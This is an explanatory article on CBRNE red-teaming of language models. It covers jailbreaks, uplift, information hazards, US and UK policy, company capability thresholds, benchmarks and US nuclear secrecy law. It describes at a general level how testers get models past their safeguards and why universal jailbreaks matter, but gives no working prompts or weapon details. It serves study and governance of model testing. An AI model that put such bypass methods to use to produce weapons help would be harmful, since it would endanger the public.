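# CBRNE categories and national-security rules in AI red-teaming research

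## What CBRNE red-teaming is and how it became a security matter

In CBRNE red-teaming, people act as an adversary would to test whether an AI model will help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. (CBRN is the same list without explosives.) The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text, including scientific writing. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and add other protections. Red-teamers try to get past the protections and report what happens. Some work for the developer or under contract to it, some work for government institutes, and some are independent researchers who test public models.

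Much of CBRNE red-teaming resembles ordinary security testing of software. Someone who finds a flaw in a payroll program can usually publish the details once the company has fixed it. But when a tester gets a model to explain part of a weapon, the explanation stays dangerous after the fix, and a company policy, a law or a security agency may limit what the tester can do with it.

### The basic terms

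President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testing often takes place in a controlled environment and with the developer. The flaws can be harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour or risks of misuse, so the term covers much more than weapons.

Suppose a school runs a chatbot that helps pupils with their homework but must not reveal the answers to next week's mathematics exam. If the head teacher asks two colleagues to try to get the answers out of it, they are red-teaming the chatbot.

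Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access controls meant to prevent misuse of a model. The school's chatbot is trained to decline exam questions, a member of staff reads the logs, and only pupils with a login can use it. A classifier is a separate automated system that labels requests or outputs as harmful or benign, and may block them. At the school, a second program compares each reply with the answer sheet and stops any reply that matches. The classifier may still block a tester who gets past the chatbot's own training, so reporting only that "the system refused" doesn't show which layer was responsible.

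A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give output its safeguards should block. In the school example, it is wording that gets the chatbot to hand over the answer to question 4. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The school has a much larger problem if the same wording also produces the history paper and the code for the staff-room door. Universal jailbreaks are also a larger problem for weapons, because a weapons project involves a great many questions, and a person whose jailbreak works for only one question has to search for another at the next.

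Something is dual use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The same worked solution to an equation can help one pupil revise and another cheat. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) applies the term to AI as a whole, since attackers can use the same systems directly. Large parts of chemistry and biology are dual use too, so a developer cannot have a model decline these subjects entirely without turning away students, doctors and chemical engineers.

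Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools and sources already available. A jailbreak can succeed and still provide almost no uplift. For example, if pupils jailbreak a school chatbot to get solutions that are also in a library textbook, the chatbot gives them little uplift. The school could measure this by letting one group revise with the library alone and another with the library and the chatbot, then comparing their marks.

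The last term, information hazard, comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could do harm or help someone do it. The exam answers are an information hazard until the exam is over. Bostrom deliberately left aside the harms of false information, so a model that produces confident nonsense about a weapon has shown a weak safeguard, but the nonsense is not an information hazard in his sense. Telling accurate information from nonsense may take a specialist, whose confirmation that a passage is correct makes it more useful to anyone who gets hold of it.

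### Why a result is hard to publish

Researchers normally publish enough detail for others to repeat their work. For a jailbreak, that means the prompt, the model version and the full reply, which is roughly what an attacker would want too. If the tester leaves these out, readers cannot check whether the reply was accurate, whether the safeguard failed once or every time, or whether the developer's fix works. Leaving them out can also benefit a developer with weak safeguards or a tester with a weak finding, since neither has to show the evidence.

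Some of Bostrom's distinctions show why a red-teaming paper can remain hazardous after its most sensitive lines are removed. A data hazard lies in specific data, and a tester can reduce it by cutting the model's reply from the paper. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try it, and a report that a given safeguard fails is such a demonstration. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. For example, a list of the topics that most worry experts would shorten an adversary's long search among possible ways to do harm. The prior availability of information online is therefore a weaker defence of publication than it sounds, although it remains a fair argument about uplift.

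Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. He declines to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. His typology therefore gives a tester a list of risks to consider before publishing, but no rule for deciding what to withhold.

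In CBRNE work, a single finding may contain two hazards, the method that got past the safeguard and the text the model then produced. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can often block the method, but nobody can recall the text once it has spread. Showing the method on a harmless topic, such as the exam answers, keeps the dangerous text out of the paper, but if the jailbreak is universal, readers can still use it to ask about weapons. Blocking the method is harder when a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) are openly available to download, because the developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls. The Biden White House said such models carry substantial security risks, including the removal of safeguards, as well as substantial benefits to innovation.

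### From company practice to a reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, brought red-team results into national-security law. Its central category was the "dual-use foundation model", a model with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). The model also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples of such tasks: powerful offensive cyber operations, evading human control, and "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

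That phrase expresses the idea of uplift in legal terms. It concerns what a non-expert can do with the model that they could not do before, so a model that merely discusses a weapon does not necessarily meet it. The definition also included models whose developers had added technical safeguards against the dangerous use. A developer therefore could not take its model out of the category by pointing to its refusals. A jailbreak would not put a model in the category either, because it is evidence about the safeguards, and the definition depended on the model's underlying capability.

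The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for the national defence. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies that were developing these models, or intended to, to keep the federal government informed of their training activities, who held the model weights, how the companies were protecting those weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until then, companies were to report any red-teaming they had conducted on a shorter list of dangers. That list included lowering the barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors, but did not name chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

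The order also set a lower computing threshold for biological models. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers had to give the results to the government, but the reporting section of the order did not require them to publish the results.

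The order also gave tasks to departments that had long dealt with weapons. The Department of Energy was to build tools for evaluating whether models could generate outputs that represent nuclear, biological or chemical threats, among others. The Department of Homeland Security was to assess how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons, with help from AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, and to recommend to the president how to regulate or oversee the training, deployment, publication or use of risky models. Both were to do this testing only to guard against the threats. The order also called for security reviews of federal data that could aid weapons development, and it recognised that a dataset may be harmless alone but risky when combined with other available information. A tester who cuts the sensitive lines from a paper faces the same difficulty, because the tester cannot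 know what information the reader already has.

The order had requested a presidential memorandum, which the White House issued as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its addressees included the directors of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the earlier order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it among 78 orders and memoranda. The statement of purpose that precedes the list concerns diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and does not mention AI.

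### Two institutes change their names

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to that day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications. The first example given is the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the wider national-security community, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Ten days later, the government added in a statement to Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and share its research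 with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Accounts differ on how much changed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), a critical response from a policy research group, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI. On weapons testing, Kyle and Hogarth have the stronger case, since the government chose to highlight that part of the programme. The release did change which organisations the testers work with and which subjects they exclude.

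The US AI Safety Institute followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain inside NIST (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Lutnick asked for a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

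Lutnick also complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security", while promising that AI systems would remain secure by national-security standards. Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. A statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the fact that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Both views can be right, because the attitude to regulation had plainly changed but the government still wanted someone to test models for help with biological and chemical weapons.

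### The Action Plan and the term CBRNE

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House set out its policy in *America's AI Action Plan*. Under one heading, the plan commits the government to being "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. The passage under that heading, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It names two areas of risk, cyberattacks and the development of CBRNE weapons. The plan thus added explosives to the four kinds of weapon in the 2023 order, one of several differences between official lists.

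The plan also justifies the testing on the strategic grounds that the United States leads in AI, so the risks in American models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon possess. CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have CBRNE expertise. The plan also proposes a hackathon in which American academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities, among other things. It calls on the defence, homeland-security and intelligence authorities to encourage the "responsible sharing" of information about AI vulnerabilities, but does not define responsible sharing for a jailbreak that yields weapons information.

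The plan also does not restore the duty to report, and it criticises Executive Order 14110 for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe concluded that most of the safety-related items were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, though it expected some new national-security rules to follow. Participation was still voluntary under the June 2026 executive order on government access to frontier models, JURIST reported in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Between 2023 and 2025, two administrations with opposite views on regulation both treated help with these weapons as a national-security risk that the government should test for, but they differed over whether to compel the companies.

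### The questions a tester faces

All this gives an individual tester only limited help when a model answers something it should have refused. For example, a researcher testing a public chatbot might receive a detailed reply to a question about a toxic chemical. The researcher first has to decide whether the finding belongs in the CBRNE category, since every later step depends on that. The wording may not settle it, because a reply about household safety and a reply about a weapon may share most of their vocabulary.

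If a test falls within a CBRNE category, the researcher needs to know which outputs are lawful to produce, keep and share. A careful tester settles as much of this as possible before the test begins, because a mistake is hard to undo once the text is on a laptop. One alarming reply could be a fluke, an error or a passage from a textbook, and it is little evidence of uplift until someone compares it with what was already available.

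The researcher can then decide whether to tell the developer, a government institute, or both, and how much detail each needs. Deciding what to publish comes last, because publishing rules out some later choices, while telling the developer early leaves them all open.

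## Deciding whether a finding belongs to the CBRNE category

Researchers have no single definition of CBRNE to check a finding against. Companies, lawmakers and benchmark designers each define the category for their own purposes, so the same detailed model reply about a toxic chemical can break a company's rules for users, fall below that company's threshold for dangerous capability, and fall outside a statute.

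The definitions differ in which of the five kinds of weapon they cover, how much harm they require, and whether they test content or capability. A content test checks whether the reply contains help that the model should have withheld, while a capability test checks what the model enables someone to do. In the school example, a chatbot that gives away the answer to question 4 fails a content test. But that one answer is weak evidence that the chatbot could get a pupil who skipped the whole course through the exam, which is what a capability test would check.

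An alarming reply may not be enough to show that a model crossed a threshold, because most official definitions concern capability and most red-team findings are evidence about the content of a model's replies.

The harmful outcome determines whether a finding belongs to the CBRNE category, regardless of the jailbreak used. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) separate hazards (the harmful outcomes) from attacks (the methods of producing them), because one attack can be used to produce any hazard. If a jailbreak produces text on CBRNE weapons in one test and defamation in the next, only the first result is a CBRNE finding.

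### Rules for users and thresholds for models

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has one of the broadest definitions a tester is likely to meet. It forbids users to design, make, acquire or deploy biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the same clause covers explosives, improvised explosive devices, precursors and means of delivery. It sets no minimum harm, so a device that could injure one person counts. The policy governs what users do, so a reply that helps with weapons is evidence that the model let a user do something the policy forbids.

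The older text in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* banned explosives in general terms, but only "high-yield explosives" appeared in the same clause as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newer wording puts homemade devices in that clause too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is far narrower. Its two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars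 and recent PhDs, and a weapon whose consequences would match or exceed those of COVID-19.

Anthropic labels these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes on each model's tests and safeguards. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of these cards, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1.

Anthropic has changed the upper threshold more than once. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that it added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and revised the one for novel weapons in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the text before May concerned moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic described the new text as a clarification with no change of substance. Anyone comparing two system cards should still check which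 wording applied to each.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair of thresholds. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole process for a biological threat without human intervention once connected to suitable equipment. The framework concerns "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

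OpenAI's version dates from April 2025 and may be replaced. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, much of which dates back to 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 framework.

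*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers other companies. It compares the published policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Six policies covered all four types of CBRN weapon, three covered only chemistry and biology, and two covered only biology. Cohere's policy concerned other risks, such as malware. None of the twelve listed explosives as a separate threat.

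Google DeepMind was among the six. A model reaches its threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". xAI also covered all four types of weapon, and METR notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Meta covered chemistry and biology. Its framework sets out threat scenarios, such as a small group of low-skilled people succeeding at complex laboratory work, and grades a model by how far it would uniquely enable those scenarios.

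### Laws and benchmarks

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, names CBRN among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The risk is that a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing their impact. The code does not specify a number of deaths. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, each developer that signs must define its own measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

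California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the statute. The listed kind that covers weapons is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The statute excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

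Company practice came before the legal rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the developers' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That may be one reason why both the EU code and SB 53 list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but leave out explosives.

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, defines the hazard "Indiscriminate Weapons" in its AILuminate taxonomy as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. It is one of eleven hazards in the jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues score each response on whether it legitimizes the harm and whether it enables it. This scoring focuses mainly on the response rather than the user's intent, and doesn't require an estimate of how many people could die.

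Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) also judge content in *FORTRESS*, a Scale AI benchmark. For each adversarial prompt, specialists wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful reply would contain, and a harmless prompt on a similar topic serves as a comparison. The researchers chose their subject areas from American and international law, but warn that a given reply does not necessarily break the law.

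The table compares the main definitions, with each kind of weapon shown by its letter in CBRNE.

| Definition | Letters | What it tests | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | C, B, R, N, E | Use and content: what the user does with the model | None required |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | C, B | Capability: significant help to people with basic technical training | Serious potential for catastrophic damage; no number |
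| Anthropic, CB-2 | C, B (novel weapons) | Capability: the model replaces a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | C, B; R and N for research only | Capability: help to novices (High) or experts (Critical) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, as quoted by METR | C, B, R, N | Capability: uplift to actors with low to medium resources | "Severe scale"; no number |
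| Meta, as quoted by METR | C, B | Capability: how far the model uniquely enables set scenarios | A catastrophic outcome; no number |
| xAI, as summarised by METR | C, B, R, N | Performance on quantitative benchmarks | None in METR's summary |
| EU Code of Practice | C, B, R, N | Capability, in tiers that each developer defines | Systemic risk; no number |
| California SB 53 | C, B, R, N | Capability: expert-level assistance | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
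| MLCommons, "Indiscriminate Weapons" | C, B, R, N and high-yield E | Content of the response | None per response |

### Why two thresholds can disagree about one model

An attack that killed 200 people would have four times the death toll that SB 53 requires, but would fall far below what OpenAI calls severe harm. Anthropic warns against mixing the two kinds of document. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as the destabilization of global systems, and covers the statutory meaning in separate compliance documents. Test results that place a model below CB-1 therefore don't establish that it falls outside the statute.

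The baselines for uplift differ as well. OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. California's SB 53 excludes information that a reader could find publicly today from a source other than a foundation model. If a chatbot gives a clear explanation that appeared on a public website in 2024, it might count as uplift against OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but SB 53 would probably exclude it.

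Even with a fixed baseline, the thresholds are open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the High threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to CB-1, which doesn't quantify "significantly help".

Microsoft's scale, which METR quotes, is more practical than most for grading a single finding. A model is rated low if it declines to answer or gives only information that is already public, and medium if it gives some help to an expert working on a known threat. High includes meaningful uplift to someone with a science education, and critical includes significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person. A tester can at least use the scale to rule out some levels. For example, if a specialist finds everything in the reply in an ordinary textbook,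 that reply is no reason to rate the model above low.

### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI explains more fully than most developers how it chooses which capabilities to track. It sets a threshold for a capability that meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition. It must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in that way, at that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy in practice.

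Biology fits these criteria well. A disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed, and OpenAI estimates that the worst agents could cause millions of deaths, with few defences available. Many would-be attackers lack expertise, which a language model might supply. Researchers can also measure at least part of what a model adds. METR describes tests in which biologists write difficult questions and compare a model's answers with those of experts. It also describes trials of how much a model helps novices.

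OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category and promises safeguards against both. It considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as the indicator for the whole category. A tester with a chemical finding therefore can't assume that a "High" rating reflects chemical tests.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all distinguish two ways the danger could grow. Many more people could become able to make a known weapon, or a few well-equipped people could become able to make a new one. A jailbreak of a public chatbot is mainly relevant to the first, because it concerns what an ordinary user can get. It can also be relevant to the second, but then only a specialist of the kind the model would replace can judge the reply, and there are few of them.

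### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Two leading developers used to treat all four types of CBRN weapon together and no longer do. The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a single CBRN category. The 2025 version made nuclear and radiological risks a "research category", for capabilities that do not yet meet the five criteria. Anthropic's thresholds in its 2025 policy, as quoted by METR, also covered all four types, but its current thresholds cover two.

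OpenAI gives the clearest reason for handling nuclear work differently. If a model showed dangerous nuclear ability, the company would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government because of "the complexity of classified information handling". To grade a model's answer, someone has to know the correct one, and in nuclear weapons design that may be a state secret, so a private company cannot simply hire experts to write the answers. The government already employs people with the knowledge and the clearances, which is presumably why Executive Order 14110 gave the Department of Energy the job of building such tests.

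For an outside tester, capability is much harder to judge than content. Knight and colleagues wrote 47 prompts on radiological and nuclear weapons using only unclassified information. A tester can check whether a model refuses a plainly improper request without knowing whether the answer would have worked. A nuclear jailbreak is therefore still a reportable safeguard failure, but a private tester is poorly placed to judge how dangerous the reply was and should not try to find out by collecting more such output.

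### Where explosives fit

Explosives are made from chemicals but are not chemical weapons in the usual sense, because they injure people through blast and fragments rather than poisoning. The cause of injury is a good guide to which letter of CBRNE applies. If a device used an explosive to scatter radioactive material, the finding would belong under both explosive and radiological. Knight and colleagues allow one prompt to have several labels for such overlaps.

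OpenAI's criteria make it fairly clear why the developers' frameworks leave out explosives. Mines, quarries and demolition firms use explosives every day. Most attacks with them cause far less harm than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition. Descriptions of them have circulated for decades, so it is hard to call the danger net new. If a developer set a threshold at usable help with any explosive, a fairly ordinary model might cross it, and the threshold would no longer identify the models that need exceptional protection.

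A company's usage policy can forbid help with a homemade bomb without claiming that the bomb threatens civilisation, just as it can forbid help with fraud. Testers will therefore often find explosives covered only in the usage policy.

Scale only partly explains the omission, though. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, more than three times the casualty threshold in SB 53. A similar attack carried out with a model's help would meet that threshold but still fall outside the statute's weapons clause, which lists four kinds of weapon and does not include ordinary bombs.

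Content testing has a different emphasis. Explosives are the largest CBRNE group in FORTRESS, with 65 prompts compared with 30 for biology. A lone attacker seems more likely to try a bomb than a pathogen, and the frameworks that get the most attention from regulators are the least useful for that case.

### One finding under four definitions

Suppose a tester gets a public chatbot to help with an improvised explosive, and a specialist judges the reply usable. Similar material is already public, and the device could injure a handful of people.

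Under Anthropic's usage policy, the finding clearly belongs to the CBRNE category, since the policy names improvised devices and sets no minimum level of harm. The same policy forbids jailbreaking without prior authorization from the company, so the tester needs permission before sending the first prompt. A tester without permission has broken the rules by running the test, whatever the result, and may lose the account. If the test was authorized, the reply is evidence of a safeguard failure, and the tester should report it within the limits of the authorization.

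Now suppose the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model and the tester consults OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Explosives appear in neither of its lists. The reply has no bearing on whether the model is High or Critical in biology and chemistry, and the tester should not describe it as a breach of the framework or claim that it should delay the model's release under the framework. The reply may still break other company rules.

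The finding falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. An ordinary explosive is not a CBRN weapon, and a handful of injuries is well short of 50. The public availability of similar material also counts against including it. Large developers, not outside testers, must publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the definition creates no duty for the tester, though other laws may.

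The weapons hazard in the MLCommons taxonomy covers high-yield explosives, so a small device may not qualify. A reply about such a device could instead count under the separate hazard for violent crimes. Either way, the reply is a content violation if it enables the harm, and the tester's main duty is to record the hazard, the version of the standard and who judged the reply. A human should check the verdict, since Maple and colleagues found that automated judges tended to label safe responses unsafe.

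Labelling a finding CBRNE changes what the tester may claim and which procedure applies, but not how dangerous the text is. It is sensible to use the broadest applicable definition when deciding how carefully to store and share a reply, and the exact wording of a named threshold when claiming that a model is dangerous. One reply can show that the model gave help the usage policy forbids, but the claim that the model provides CBRNE uplift needs much more evidence. In this example, the finding would count as CBRNE only because it involves explosives.

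The toxic chemical from the earlier example, by contrast, falls within the subject matter of every definition in the table. The tester still has to find out whether the reply concerns a weapon or only household safety. If it concerns a weapon, the usage policy applies immediately, but whether CB-1 and SB 53 apply cannot be decided until someone has assessed how much the model adds and how large the harm could be.

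### Is the category aimed at the right dangers?

Some critics object to the category itself. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the debate about dual-use AI has focused on hypothetical CBRN weapons and neglected existing military uses of AI. In intelligence, surveillance and target selection, a model's errors can kill civilians now. They also argued that personal data in commercial models can help an adversary build such military systems, a risk that a CBRN test would not detect. The AI Now Institute's complaint about the British institute's defence partnership is part of the same criticism.

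The company documents give this some support. None of the thresholds in the table concerns targeting or surveillance. Anthropic's usage policy forbids weapons targeting and battlefield management, but the company may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Red-teaming with an ordinary account shows what the public can get from the model, but not what a defence ministry can get under such a contract.

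A related objection concerns harms that aren't measured in deaths. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing and held that OpenAI was not excused just because many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole. A high threshold for severity tends to exclude harms that are gradual or hard to count.

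The main reply is that rare disasters need separate treatment because ordinary priorities neglect them. Knight and colleagues suggest that investment in monitoring national-security risks may be inadequate because these risks have a higher impact but a lower likelihood. If there were one chance in a thousand each year of an attack that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, but in most years nobody would die. A company can learn from its own records how to handle fraud or harassment better, but it cannot learn about pandemics that way. OpenAI similarly argues that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred.

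That calculation is weak because its one-in-a-thousand figure is invented. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often AI help would turn a failed biological attack into a successful one, and people can justify almost any amount of attention by imagining a large enough disaster. Still, the risk has become somewhat less hypothetical since 2024. If Anthropic was right that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1, the capability already exists, although the attack is still hypothetical.

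The reply is a good argument for keeping a separate category with strict handling rules. It does not show that the category deserves most of the money or most of the testers, and Khlaaf and her colleagues are strongest on this point. The developers do not claim that the category covers everything. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their frameworks are one part of a wider set of safety measures, and MLCommons lists indiscriminate weapons beside suicide, hate and child sexual exploitation. Officials or companies cause confusion when they describe a CBRN result as a measure of "national security risk" in general, because a model could refuse every weapons question in such a test and still choose targets badly for an army.

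## Checking what the law allows a tester to produce and share

A tester with a CBRNE finding has to check the law as well as the contract with the developer, because the developer's permission to test its model doesn't legalize a crime or replace an export licence. Most of the relevant statutes predate chatbots and contain no reference to model output.

Under American criminal law, a tester's liability depends largely on what he or she intended or knew. A British prosecutor can start from possession of a document and leave the tester to explain why he or she had it. Export controls can apply even when a researcher sends information to a colleague and neither intends harm.

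### Nuclear information

American law can treat information as secret even if a private person worked it out, most clearly when it concerns nuclear weapons. A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information.

The protected category, Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or moved it to another category. The definition is based on subject matter and makes no exception for private authors.

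The Energy Department's regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), applies to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the department's director of classification decides. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. These provisions fit together awkwardly because a tester's transcript might count as classified before any official has seen it.

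Most chatbot replies about nuclear subjects fall well outside this category. The department presumes that basic science, most information on civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. But a leak doesn't automatically declassify information, so finding a passage online does not prove that it is legal to share.

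The penalties are in title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data that way. Acquiring the data is an offence under the same title only if the person has that intent, so a private tester who unexpectedly receives a reply containing Restricted Data is in a much safer position than one who forwards it.

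A separate section of the U.S. Code covers current and former federal employees and contractors. They commit an offence if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorized person and have reason to believe both that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorized. Prosecutors do not have to show intent to injure the country. The maximum fine is only $12,500, but the offence could apply to an outside evaluator who once had a contract with a federal agency.

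### The Progressive case

The best-known test of these powers came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. He said the information was already public. The managing editor sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

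In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed material. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts. Warren found that some important concepts were not public. He also held that the public facts did not protect the article as a whole, because the author had needed expertise to select and combine the relevant ones. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and build a bomb sooner.

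Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, though a later court could correct the error, while wrongly allowing publication might help bring about a nuclear war. But if a judge need not estimate how likely the catastrophe is, this argument would justify almost any restriction on speech about nuclear weapons.

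The injunction did not last long. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed the secret. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. The government gave up after a newspaper published a second letter, by Charles Hansen. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entry for 1 October 1979 records only that the court dismissed the case. The article appeared in November.

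As a result, no appeals court ruled on the merits. MTSU's entry describes Warren's opinion as continuing precedent, but a district court's opinion doesn't bind other courts, and this one concerned the hydrogen bomb, the most destructive type of weapon. The case is better evidence that the government may try to block publication than that it would succeed in court.

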